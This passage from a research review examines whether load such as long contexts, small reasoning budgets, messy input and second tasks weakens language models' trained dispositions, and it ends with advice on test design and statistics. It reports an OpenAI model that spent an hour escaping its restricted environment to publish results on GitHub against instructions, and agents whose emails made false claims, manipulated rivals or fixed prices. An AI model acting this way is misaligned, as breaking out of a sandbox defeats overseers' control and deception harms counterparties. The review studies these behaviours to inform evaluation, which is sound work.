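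Comparing short chats with long agent runs can also mislead, because agents have tools as well as longer contexts. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

### Honesty over a simulated year

A simulated year of business should reveal whether long runs steadily erode trained behaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. The agents used 13 different models, and their instructions were to make a profit, with no mention of honesty. Li and colleagues classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned. About two thirds of those contained false factual claims, and most of the rest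 involved manipulation or price fixing.

Misaligned emails became rarer over the year. The odds that an email was misaligned fell by 10.5 percent with every 30 simulated days (odds ratio 0.895, 95% interval 0.836 to 0.959). Over 12 such periods, the odds would fall to about a quarter of their starting value, so a rate of 20 percent would fall to about 6 percent.

Li and colleagues had expected a rise, and they offer three possible explanations for the fall. Agents may test their competitors early and then settle into a routine. They may have less reason to scheme against competitors as the end of the year approaches. Or the worst-behaved agents may go bankrupt and stop sending emails. Bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation, because the odds fell by about the same amount within individual agents' runs.

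Simulated time is only a rough guide to context length, since software can drop or summarise older text. The measure of honesty is also rough. Agents could have checked all 137 of their false claims about payments against a bank record, but failing to check is not necessarily lying. Li and colleagues confirmed a misaligned intention in only 15 percent of the misaligned emails for which they could see the agent's reasoning.

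When at least one of the last five emails from a competitor had been misaligned, the odds of a misaligned email in return were 1.65 times as high. An agent's own misaligned emails were similarly associated with later ones. These results are observational, but they fit the conversations and the investment experiments, in which bad behaviour already in the context tended to continue. A long run in which little goes wrong may give a model no bad behaviour to copy.

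### Is "fatigue" a fair description?

Some models appear to give up when a task gets long. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. Every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes stopped and said that a solution would take too much space.

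This accounted for 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 percent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After controlling for the model and the number of disks, answers that mentioned a lack of room were about 15 percentage points less likely to be right. Those that were right were 54 percent longer.

Igbinedion and colleagues call this "context anxiety" and attribute it partly to models' poor estimates of effort. Models that complained of a lack of room overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 percent, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. The researchers asked for these estimates only after the models had finished, so the estimates do not prove that overestimating made the models give up.

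Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on successful reasoning that contained no such complaints, using only puzzles with an even number of disks. The model's rate of complaints then fell from 28 to 12 percent on five-disk puzzles and from 63 to 34 percent on seven-disk puzzles.

These models misjudged the work still to come and could give up before making a real attempt. "Fatigue" is not a fair description of this, because people tire from work they have already done. Training can also produce the opposite fault. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent solved one task in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13 rounds of work. A version with twice the training horizon solved it in 3 of 8 and averaged 23 rounds. On another task, the second version often had a working solution, then kept correcting small details until it broke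 something.

OpenAI's long-running model failed by persisting when it should have stopped, which a tired worker would be unlikely to do. Its instructions were to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on the public site GitHub instead.

Serval's bookkeeping task also gives little support to the idea of fatigue. The model had to flag any code it had seen before, and it made more mistakes after the 200th record. But when a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Most of the extra mistakes were missed repeats from much further back or new codes wrongly flagged as repeats. The model was no worse at the same task late in the run, but it had more earlier codes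 to search and to confuse with new ones.

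## What do competing tasks and degraded inputs do to a model?

Even a short prompt can put a model under load if it contains a second task, competing instructions, or text that is out of order or badly typed. These conditions can greatly lower accuracy, even when the prompt still contains everything the model needs. There is much less evidence on whether they weaken trained dispositions, because most experiments measure only whether the model answers correctly.

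### The same problem, presented differently

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CogLoadBench that keeps each problem fixed and changes only its presentation. It has three kinds of problem:

- **Mathematics:** Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out four sets of 11, gets back 19 and loses 10. How many does she have now?
- **Contextual reasoning:** One invented substance turns into another over five steps, and the model has to name the first.
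- **Analogies:** The model works out a rule from a few examples, such as putting an exclamation mark before a code, and applies it to a new code.

Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 4 to 14 billion weights, using 200 problems in each condition. Most prompts contained the target problem and several others, then repeated the target's question at the end. The researchers changed the presentation in five ways, by varying the number of other problems, varying how closely these resembled the target, adding a second task, shuffling the statements, and replacing one element with a reference or gap that the model had to work out. The table shows the models' average accuracy before and after each change.

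| Change | Mathematics | Contextual reasoning | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems in the prompt instead of 1 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3% | 93.3 → 78.6% | 75.5 → 38.3% |
| Other problems resemble the target | 87.8 → 79.7% | 93.8 → 97.8% | 52.3 → 21.0% |
| Remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5% | 97.2 → 95.9% | 45.0 → 38.5% |
| Count the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2% | 97.2 → 94.8% | 45.0 → 40.8% |
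| Multiply two numbers | 88.3 → 85.1% | 97.2 → 94.3% | 45.0 → 38.6% |
| Shuffle statements within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3% | 97.9 → 95.4% | 49.7 → 29.0% |
| Shuffle statements across problems | 89.5 → 55.1% | 97.9 → 83.7% | 49.7 → 18.5% |
| Leave one element to be inferred | 88.9 → 81.0% | 91.3 → 54.4% | 48.6 → 37.3% |

In mathematics, shuffling statements across problems lowered the models' scores the most, by 34 points. The order of the statements doesn't change how many tarts Julia has left, since the model only has to add and subtract, and each statement kept a label showing which problem it belonged to. The scores apparently fell because the models had to pick out the relevant statements.

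Performance on contextual reasoning fell most when one element was left to be inferred. One prompt says that Yomubu becomes Rodipu and that "the latter" is converted into Tisape. The answer is the same, but the model has to work out an extra step, so this is a borderline case of load. In mathematics, "the first person mentioned" replaced a name. In a prompt with ten problems, a model could reasonably take the phrase to mean the first person in the whole prompt.

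The memory task lowered four models' mathematics scores by between 1 and 6 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 14.5, so the average misleadingly shows almost no effect. Llama also gained 11.5 points when the added task was to multiply two numbers, so the added instruction may have changed how it approached the problems. Remembering three words was probably a light load for the other models, since they could copy the words from the prompt.

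Larger models also do worse when the prompt includes irrelevant material. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer. The average score fell from 74.4 to 47.5 when the prompt contained 50 contract passages instead of one, and from 45.7 to 23.7 when it contained seven papers instead of one. The prompts with more material were also much longer, so length may explain part of the fall.

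None of these results test a disposition. CogLoadBench's problems are closer to control items, because pre-training doesn't favour any particular wrong answer to them. They show how large a general decline can be and how much it depends on the task. Shuffling across problems lowered scores by 34 points in mathematics but only 14 in contextual reasoning, so a researcher can't use the decline on one kind of task as the baseline for another.

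### A score for load inside the model

Gupta and colleagues developed the Extraneous Load Score because a wrong answer alone does not show whether the problem was too hard or the presentation too confusing. They calculate the score from a model's internal activity as it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. They take 30 measurements, such as how strongly the model's units respond and how similar its internal representation of the question is to that of the surrounding text. A small neural network, trained on pairs of prompts that presented the same problem with low and high load, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1.

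The first test was whether the score could separate high-load from low-load prompts on problems outside its training data. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen high-load prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen low-load one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. That chance was above 0.99 for extra problems, second tasks and shuffling; 0.92 for similar problems; and 0.71 for elements left to be inferred.

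They also checked that the score did not simply measure difficulty. Harder versions of the tasks lowered accuracy by 17 points on the mathematics problems and 57 points on the analogies. But the score changed by only about 6 percent of the usual gap between low-load and high-load prompts, rising for mathematics and falling for analogies.

However, the score worked poorly on kinds of load missing from its training. It got 0.46 for second tasks and 0.47 for elements left to be inferred, no better than guessing. Training on just four pairs of the missing kind raised the average over all five kinds from 0.65 to 0.85. This suggests there is no single internal state of being under load. The network may also detect shuffled text or an extra task in a prompt without measuring how much it interferes with the model.

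A second version of the score, fitted to losses in accuracy, correctly identified the more harmful of two load settings 87 percent of the time. But Gupta and colleagues fitted it using the same settings that it later ranked, so recognising the setting might again have been enough to produce this result. When they used the score to adjust two models' internal states while the models processed contracts and papers, performance improved by an average of only 0.42 points.

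### Irrelevant material in multi-step reasoning

To separate the effect of irrelevant content from that of length, Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, gave five models 200 questions that required combining several facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85 percent correctly without extra text, 82 percent with neutral filler, and 72 percent when passages from unrelated documents made up 80 percent of the prompt. This suggests that the content of the passages did harm beyond their length, although the margins of error for the 82 and 72 percent scores overlap.

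Three of the other four models scored zero even without load, so load could not lower their scores. The fourth, GPT-4o, fell from 65 to 55 percent under load, but the drop was not statistically reliable, and some of its outputs stopped before the final answer.

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) covers more models but separates load from difficulty less well. It tested 22 reasoning models on puzzles in which a series of statements changes what people are wearing, eating or listening to, and the model has to say how one person ends up. Longer puzzles lowered accuracy the most. When the number of statements rose from 20 to 50, one 70-billion-parameter model fell from 89 to 66 percent, while GPT-5 fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

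Irrelevant statements had a less regular effect, and accuracy was often lowest when a puzzle mixed them with relevant ones. Kaiser and colleagues kept the total number of statements fixed, so puzzles with more irrelevant statements had more distractions but fewer changes to the person in question to work out. This could explain the pattern.

### When a second task favours the plausible reading

Pre-training teaches a model what usually happens in the world, and this can mislead it when a sentence describes something absurd. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, compared sentences such as these:

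- **Conflict item:** "The bartender was blended by the cocktail."
- **Control item:** "The cocktail was blended by the bartender."

Both sentences have the same grammar, but the first conflicts with common sense. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail has replaced the first sentence's literal meaning with a more plausible one.

Seven models read such sentences in three conditions. In the first, the text was clean. In the second, arithmetic problems alternated with the words of the sentence, and the model could ignore them. In the third, the text was just as messy, but the model also had to solve the problems. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of a second task from that of messy text.

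For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was larger when the models had to solve the arithmetic. This is a selective decline, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered nearly everything correctly. The messy text alone was enough to make the other four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, favour the plausible reading, and solving the arithmetic made no clear further difference.

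The three affected models made more mistakes on sentences that still sound sensible without their small grammatical words, as "Bartender blended cocktail" does. They were also wrong more often when the correct answer was "no", so a general bias toward "yes" may have contributed, as it may have in the speeded tests of unwarranted purposes. But this bias can't explain all the errors, because load also made models answer "no" more often when an implausible sentence did mean what the question asked.

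Emura and Sugawara included only sentence types that a model understood at least 80 percent of the time without load. But they did not match the starting accuracy of plausible and implausible sentences, so the implausible ones may have been harder to begin with. They also discarded trials with wrong arithmetic, and the two tasks may have interfered most in those trials.

A small test with people gave similar results. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points with clean text, 3.5 with messy text and 6.4 with the arithmetic task. Only 14 people remained after exclusions, too few for a reliable test.

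This experiment has the conflict and control items that most studies of load in models lack, though the behavior it tests, reading a sentence literally, is not a disposition like honesty or refusal.

### Many instructions at once

Fine-tuning trains models to follow instructions, so testing how many they can follow at once comes closer to testing a trained disposition. The other rules in a prompt act as load on following any single rule, as long as they don't change what following that rule requires.

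Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini rules that were as simple and separate as possible, each requiring it to replace a particular word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Other work that Kutomanov reviews tested 20 models on writing a business report containing 500 required words. The best model included 68 percent of them.

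In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about wording and format. With 80 rules, no model ever obeyed all of them. Perfect compliance with that many rules would be rare even without a collapse in performance. A model that obeyed each rule 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 in only about 1.7 percent of its answers (0.95⁸⁰).

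The kind of rule matters as well as the number of rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 almost always kept to a line-length limit in code when it was the only style rule. With five other style rules, Gemini's success rate fell to 20 percent and Claude's to 2 percent. Some of those rules may have made the lines longer, which would have made the limit harder to meet as well as adding load.

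A model can also become less reliable at following a single instruction when it has other work to do. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), Mittal gave three models writing tasks with one rule about format, then added other tasks. The models followed the rule 86 to 89 percent of the time when they had only the writing tasks, and 67 to 72 percent of the time when they also had five arithmetic problems.

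Rules that applied only at the end of an answer were especially vulnerable. When one arithmetic problem was added, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with an instruction to finish with an exact phrase fell by 50 points. Compliance with instructions to avoid certain words stayed steady in all three models. A model can apply a word ban at every step, but it has to produce a closing phrase at one moment, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the instruction. Each type of rule had only six test prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

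If trained habits follow the same pattern, a habit of ending medical answers with advice to see a doctor would fail more easily than a habit of avoiding insults. But Mittal tested only rules stated in the prompt, and trained habits may behave differently.

Putting the rule in a prominent position and adding a reminder raised compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. But these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a separate test with up to five rules at once, adding only the reminder improved compliance by an average of 2 to 6 points.

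### Messy text, honesty and bias

Patients rarely describe an illness as a clinician would. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 open models on 1,000 medical exam cases retold in different voices. Accuracy was 9.6 points lower when the voice suggested the patient's social class or culture. The loss persisted even when the retelling contained the original case word for word, so missing facts can't explain it. Having the model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary halved the loss.

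That improvement fits the idea that decoding the account had interfered with answering the question. But a voice that suggests class or culture may also trigger stereotypes, which fine-tuning is supposed to discourage. The two explanations are hard to separate when the same change makes the text harder to process and gives the model information about the patient.

Typing errors and extra spaces carry less social information. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added them to patients' messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. The models' advice about managing a problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often with typing errors and about 6 points more often with extra spaces. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men.

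This gap between women and men would be a selective decline if it were larger than the gap with clean text and the cases were otherwise comparable. However, the messages from men and women described different patients. Gourabathina and colleagues also swapped patients' genders within messages, but they tested this separately from the extra spaces. Combining the two changes would show whether messy text makes a model treat the same case differently depending on the patient's gender.

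Damaged inputs could also test honesty. Blur in a photograph of a prescription merely adds load as long as the text is legible. If it hides the dose, the model should say it can't read the dose, but pre-training favours filling in a common one.

None of the experiments described here tests a model's honesty when its input has transcription errors, missing passages or poor images. The closest evidence comes from clean text with a fact missing. Eliav asked models 5,760 questions about facts that a text did not contain, and they never invented an answer. When the text approached the maximum length a model could handle, the main new problem was that the model often refused to answer. Damaged text may make invented answers more likely, because a model can fill in the rest of a partly legible number.

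Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests that include images. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found harmful answers in 15 to 88 percent of multi-image tasks, depending on the model. But they designed the tasks to conceal harmful intent, so the results do not isolate the effect of load. Pairing an openly harmful request with several ordinary images would better test whether extra visual material weakens refusal.

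### Reduced numerical precision

Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. Quantization degrades the model rather than the input, so it is not load as defined here. The closest human comparison is with the Alzheimer's patients who, without any time pressure, judged the sun to be alive, since in both cases the change is in the system that produces the answer.

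Quantization could in principle remove what fine-tuning added. Suppose a weight can take only 16 values, evenly spaced between −1 and 1, about 0.133 apart. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.45, rounding would erase the change, because both numbers round to 0.467. If many small changes disappeared this way, the model's earlier tendencies might return while most of its general ability survived.

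But rounding can also enlarge a change. If a weight moves from 0.39 to 0.41, its rounded value moves from 0.333 to 0.467. If fine-tuning raised a large number of evenly scattered weights by 0.03, about 22.5 percent of them would cross a rounding boundary and rise by 0.133, while the rest would round to the same values as before. The average change would still be 0.03, so rounding would add noise to the disposition without systematically removing it.

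The arithmetic alone can't show which effect matters more in a real model, where some weights affect a disposition much more than others. Researchers would have to give the same conflict and control items to both the original and compressed models. Until they do, a good result for the original model is only indirect evidence about the version people use.

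## Which load conditions should be tested, and how?

A test of a trained disposition should use loads that models meet in ordinary use, and it should distinguish a decline in that disposition from a general decline in performance. Psychology experiments suggest which loads do harm, and the mistakes in them show what to avoid when designing the test.

### Matching human loads to model conditions

The table lists the main loads that psychologists have studied and the closest condition for a model. The second column covers any harm to performance, because few of the studies tested for a selective decline. The last column suggests a realistic dose, meaning an amount of load that a model could plausibly encounter in use.

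| Load on people | Evidence of harm in people | Closest model condition | Shared mechanism | Realistic dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Strong when people have to search or calculate | Small reasoning budget | Yes: fewer successive steps | Half the model's usual reasoning, a quarter, then none |
| Badly organised material | Good for learning, thin for trained reasoning | Shuffled or messy input | Partly: extra work to find what matters | Real users' messages, with every needed fact present |
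| Second task | Mixed, with many null results | Second task in the same prompt | Partly: attention is divided, but the text remains | A task at about 60% of the hardest level the model can manage alone |
| Long working day | Weak | Long context | None: weights do not tire | 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens from real sessions |
| Interruption | No clear loss of accuracy, but people sometimes fail to resume | Unrelated request partway through a task | Weak: the earlier text is usually still there | One or two short requests |
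| High stakes | Moderate, and different for different skills | Prompt that stresses the stakes | None known | Test separately, as an incentive |
| Lack of sleep | Strong for attention, weak for reasoning | None | None | None |

Economists have tried to make people decide more intuitively by loading their memory with a second task. In *Cognitive Load in Economic Decisions*, Alós-Ferrer, Ritschel and Achtziger (2022) report mixed success, many null results and no clear general pattern.

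The strength of the evidence in people is not enough to decide whether a load is worth testing in models. Lack of sleep has no counterpart in a model, so there is nothing to test, however strong the evidence that it impairs people. Long contexts are worth testing whether or not long working days impair people.

### Ranking the conditions

A load deserves priority if models often meet it and it already seems to change their dispositions. It also helps if researchers can vary the load without changing anything else. On these grounds, a sensible order is:

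1. Small reasoning budget
2. Long context
3. Shuffled or messy input
4. Second task
5. Interruption

The reasoning budget should be tested first, mainly because the results are easy to interpret. Researchers can keep the prompt identical and change only how much the model may write. Developers and users also routinely choose low settings to save money, and less reasoning has already made some models more biased or less honest.

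The evidence on whether reasoning helps models refuse harmful requests is mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on prompts where it had to piece together a harmful aim from separate parts. The model gave safe replies 72 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 91 to 92 percent at medium or high effort. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning strongly indicates whether it will refuse, and that further reasoning often changes little. Both results make sense if reasoning matters mainly when the harm is hard to see. Tests of refusals under a small reasoning budget should therefore include requests whose harm takes some working out.

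Long contexts are the second priority for testing because agents now work in them for hours, and models' refusals, manner and goals have all shifted in them. They are harder to study because researchers have to separate the effect of length from the effect of the earlier content. A company that runs agents on long tasks at a fixed high reasoning effort should test long contexts first.

Messy input ranks above second tasks partly because it is more common. In CogLoadBench, shuffling statements across problems also lowered accuracy in mathematics far more than any added task did. But there is very little evidence about how messy input affects dispositions, so its rank is a guess about where problems might be found.

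Second tasks have had weak effects on models in well-controlled tests. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many identical items a model could count before it got the exact number wrong more often than right. They then had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash do another task at the same time. Only one of three tasks clearly lowered Claude's limit, to 67 percent of its usual value. One task lowered Gemini's limit to 81 percent, but this was not reliably worse than the 91 percent it reached with an equally long prompt that contained no extra task.

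The strongest evidence against this low ranking is an experiment by Emura and Sugawara, one of the best-designed studies of load in models, in which a second task did produce a selective decline. However, the experiment put arithmetic between the words of a sentence, which users almost never do. A more realistic version would make two ordinary requests in one message.

Prompts that stress high stakes are not on the list because, like stated deadlines, they are incentives and not load.

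### Choosing the items and doses

The basic design has four cells, with conflict items and control items each tested with and without load. Suppose developers have trained a model to tell users when a document does not contain the answer to their question. A conflict item could be a contract with no end date and the question "When does this contract end?" Pre-training makes the model inclined to give a plausible date, while the trained answer is that the contract gives none. A control item could ask the same question about a similar contract that starts on 1 March and runs for 18 months. The model has to work out the date, but it has no earlier tendency to give a wrong answer.

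Without load, the model should fail about equally often on both kinds of item, which was not the case in the speeded studies of unwarranted purposes. If accuracy starts at the same level on both kinds, the one with the larger drop under load has the larger drop on any reasonable scale. Researchers can find such items by testing a large pool without load and keeping those with similar failure rates. They should then measure the rates again in fresh runs, because some items will have looked easy or hard by luck.

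Correct answers should also be about equally long. If admitting that a date is missing takes 60 words and giving a date takes five, a tight output limit will cut off more of the honest replies. That would look like a selective decline even if the disposition were intact.

Each kind of load needs testing at several levels, for example none, light, moderate and heavy. A light load may change nothing, and a very heavy one may make the model fail almost every item of both kinds. Testing only at those extremes could miss a level in between where performance declines on just one kind of item. Testing two kinds of item at four levels, with 500 runs for each combination, takes 4,000 runs per kind of load.

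Researchers should analyse the reasoning budget they assigned, not the amount of reasoning the model used. Models tend to write more on hard items, so comparing long and short reasoning would confuse difficulty with load, as comparing quick and slow chess moves does. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of reasoning in different languages, treats the assigned budgets as separate categories, so it does not assume that each extra token has the same effect. It also requires the analysis code to be final before the researchers see any outcomes, because otherwise they could try several budgets and report only the one with a striking result.

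A load that adds text needs a comparison prompt of the same length that adds no work. Dai and Fan used a simple reading question and a grid puzzle with the answer printed beside it. With these, the two models counted to between 90 and 103 percent of their usual limits, so the extra text alone might account for a fall of up to 10 percent.

### Checking that the load worked

A preregistered online experiment with 3,667 adults in the UK shows why researchers can't take a load's effect for granted. It compared 16 techniques: eight meant to make people reflect more, six meant to make them rely on intuition, and two versions of the two-response procedure. Participants answered five reasoning problems that had tempting wrong answers.

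Of the 14 techniques in which people answered only once, five failed. Answers did not improve when people had to wait 10 or 20 seconds, were told to rely on reason, or wrote about a time when careful reasoning had served them well. Writing about a time when intuition had served them well did not make people more intuitive. In the two-response procedures, second answers were better than first answers, but no better than those of people who answered once without a time limit.

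Some of the techniques that worked were weak. Remembering a dot pattern had an effect of no more than 0.23 standard deviations. With a five-second limit, people typically took seven seconds, and only 30 percent of answers met the limit. A task meant to impose more load may not do so. The experimenters also tried five dots in a four-by-four grid instead of four in a three-by-three grid, but people recognised the supposedly harder patterns slightly more often, 87 percent of the time compared with 84.

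The loads also caused different mistakes. Time pressure increased both the tempting errors and the other errors, while the memory task reliably increased only the tempting ones. A memory task might therefore be better for exposing people's intuitions, although this load was so weak that it could have caused a few other errors that the experiment missed.

Participants' reports of their own reasoning were a poor guide to their performance. Telling people to rely on reason changed how much reasoning they reported but not how well they did, and the memory tasks lowered performance without changing what people reported. Testers would therefore be unwise to rely on a model's own report of whether a prompt had overloaded it.

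Researchers can check the load more directly in a model than in a person. If they limit reasoning, they should count the reasoning tokens and confirm that the model produced none when reasoning was off. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and included only models in which the off setting was verified to work. If researchers add a second task, they should grade it separately to see whether the model did it.

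Researchers also need a set of check problems that the load should affect. Long arithmetic would suit a test with a small reasoning budget, but counting identical items would not. Across Dai and Fan's 77 pairs, reasoning typically multiplied token use by 224 but left the median counting limit unchanged. A researcher who used counting as the check would conclude that even removing all reasoning had no effect.

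A null result is informative when a check shows that the load worked. In one economics experiment, a memory load made people worse at reasoning tasks but did not make their choices less consistent, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small difference. Because the load impaired reasoning, a failed manipulation can't easily explain the null result. The same logic applies if a model's arithmetic collapses under load but its honesty doesn't change.

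Repeating each test also matters. In single tests, asking models to apply a rule to a row of numbers while counting lowered their limits by 36 and 28 percent. When Dai and Fan ran each test five times, the average loss was no greater than with the comparison prompts.

### Keeping every run

Researchers often discard runs that went wrong, which can create the appearance of an effect where none exists. In *Registered Replication Report* (2017), 21 laboratories repeated an experiment on whether hurried people are more generous. Participants decided how much money to give to a shared project, either quickly or after a forced delay. In the hurried group, 65.9 percent broke the time rule, compared with 7.5 percent in the delayed group.

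Hurried people gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others when the researchers included everyone, but appeared to give 10.37 points more when the researchers included only those who had followed the time rule. People who managed to answer in time probably differed from those who did not, so excluding the slower ones made the two groups less comparable. The combined results show no sign that time pressure changed generosity.

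Suppose a token limit cuts off 100 of 500 loaded runs before the model answers, and the model gives the trained answer in 376 of the other 400. If researchers drop the unfinished runs, adherence (the share of runs with the trained answer) is 94 percent. If they count them all as failures, it is 75.2 percent, and if they count them all as successes, it is 95.2 percent. The unfinished runs may well include the hardest items, so 94 percent could be far too high.

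Discarding trials in which the model got the second task wrong, as Emura and Sugawara did, carries a similar risk. A model may do well on one task at the expense of the other. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to apply a rule to a grid while counting, it kept 89 percent of its counting limit but got the grid right only 65 percent of the time. Keeping only the trials with a correct grid would remove many of the trials the load affected most.

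Researchers should decide in advance how to count unfinished, garbled and irrelevant replies, use the same rule in every cell, and report the number of such replies in each. If an item turns out to be faulty, they should remove it from all conditions, not just the one in which they noticed the fault.

### Measuring selective decline

Percentage points are a poor measure of decline when items start at different levels of accuracy. A fall from 99 to 96 percent is only three points, but it quadruples the failures. Log-odds avoid much of this problem. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 96 percent, the odds are 24 to 1 and the log-odds are 3.18.

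Selective decline is the fall in log-odds on conflict items minus the fall in log-odds on control items. The table shows an invented example with two possible sets of control results.

| Items | Without load | With load | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict items | 96% | 84% | 12 | 1.52 |
| Control items, version A | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Control items, version B | 99% | 96% | 3 | 1.42 |

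With version A, the selective decline is 1.52 − 0.75 = 0.77. Load multiplied the odds of failure by 4.6 on conflict items and by 2.1 on control items, a factor about 2.2 times as large on conflict items. With version B, the selective decline is only 0.10. The difference between the falls on conflict and control items is 9 percentage points in version B and 7 in version A, so comparing only percentage points would rank the versions in the wrong order.

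Using log-odds can also change how we read real data. In Emura and Sugawara's small test with people, the arithmetic task widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences in percentage points. In log-odds, their rounded figures give a gap of 0.50 with clean text and 0.42 with arithmetic, so the percentage-point gap may have grown only because people did worse on everything.

The result also needs a margin of error. With n independent runs in a cell, the variance of its log-odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)). The standard error of the selective decline is the square root of the sum of the four cells' variances. In version A, with 500 runs per cell, it is 0.36, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.48, so even 2,000 runs give only weak evidence of a selective decline. If the true decline were 0.77, a test of this size would detect it only about 57 percent of the time.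 Raising that to 80 percent would take about 860 runs per cell.

These calculations assume the runs are independent, but several runs on one item usually are not. Suppose the 500 runs consist of 10 on each of 50 items, and results on the same item have a correlation of 0.3. They carry about as much information as 500/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 135, independent runs, and the interval widens to between −0.59 and 2.14. Running new items therefore adds more information than repeating runs on the same items.

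Testing the model on the same items with and without load recovers some precision, because differences in item difficulty partly cancel out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains how to calculate errors when two models answer the same questions or when questions come in related groups. The same methods work for one model tested under two conditions.

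Researchers can estimate everything together with the model

log-odds = a + bC + cL + dCL + u,

where C is 1 for conflict items and 0 for control items, L is 1 with load and 0 without, and u allows some items to be harder than others. Leaving out u, version A gives a = 2.94, b = 0.23, c = −0.75 and d = −0.77. The selective decline is −d, the extra fall that conflict items suffer under load. With several doses, each dose gets its own c and d.

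A model that succeeds in every run has infinite log-odds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports log-odds, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100, and avoids infinite values by in effect adding one success and one failure to each count. This turns 500 successes in 500 runs into 501 in 502, with log-odds of 6.2. But 50 in 50 would become 51 in 52, with log-odds of 3.9, so the result depends heavily on the number of runs when the success rate is near 100%.

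Grading errors also matter more when accuracy is near 100 percent. If a model is right 99.9 percent of the time and the grader misjudges one reply in 100, the measured rate is about 98.9 percent, and the log-odds drop from 6.9 to 4.5. A crude grader can also hide effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested how the framing of harmful requests affected 35 models' replies. Of 140 effects, 21 were statistically significant when a language model graded the replies, but only one was when a keyword search graded them.

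Items still need to be well matched when results are compared in log-odds. The comparison is fair only if an ordinary distraction multiplies the odds of failure by the same amount on easy and hard items, and nobody has shown that it always does. The result depends on this assumption in version B, where the control items start with a quarter as many failures as the conflict items, but the assumption hardly matters in version A because the starting rates are so close.

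If a selective decline appears, the two-response test can help show whether the model had relied on reasoning to correct an earlier tendency.

### Why the failure rate still matters

A model with a small selective decline can still be unsafe. In version B, the disposition declines only slightly more than general performance, but the model fails on 16 percent of conflict items under load, four times as often as without it. An invented contract date harms the user just as much when the model's arithmetic has also got worse.

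The cause matters more to the developer who has to fix the problem. A selective decline suggests training the disposition in more varied conditions, while a general decline suggests reducing the load, perhaps by allowing more reasoning or keeping irrelevant text out of the context.

A large selective decline can also involve few failures. If adherence falls from 99.99 to 99.9 percent while performance on control items stays the same, the selective decline is 2.3, three times as large as in version A, but the model fails only once in 1,000 runs. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and how often people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At this rate, a million queries under load would produce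 about 1,000 failures.

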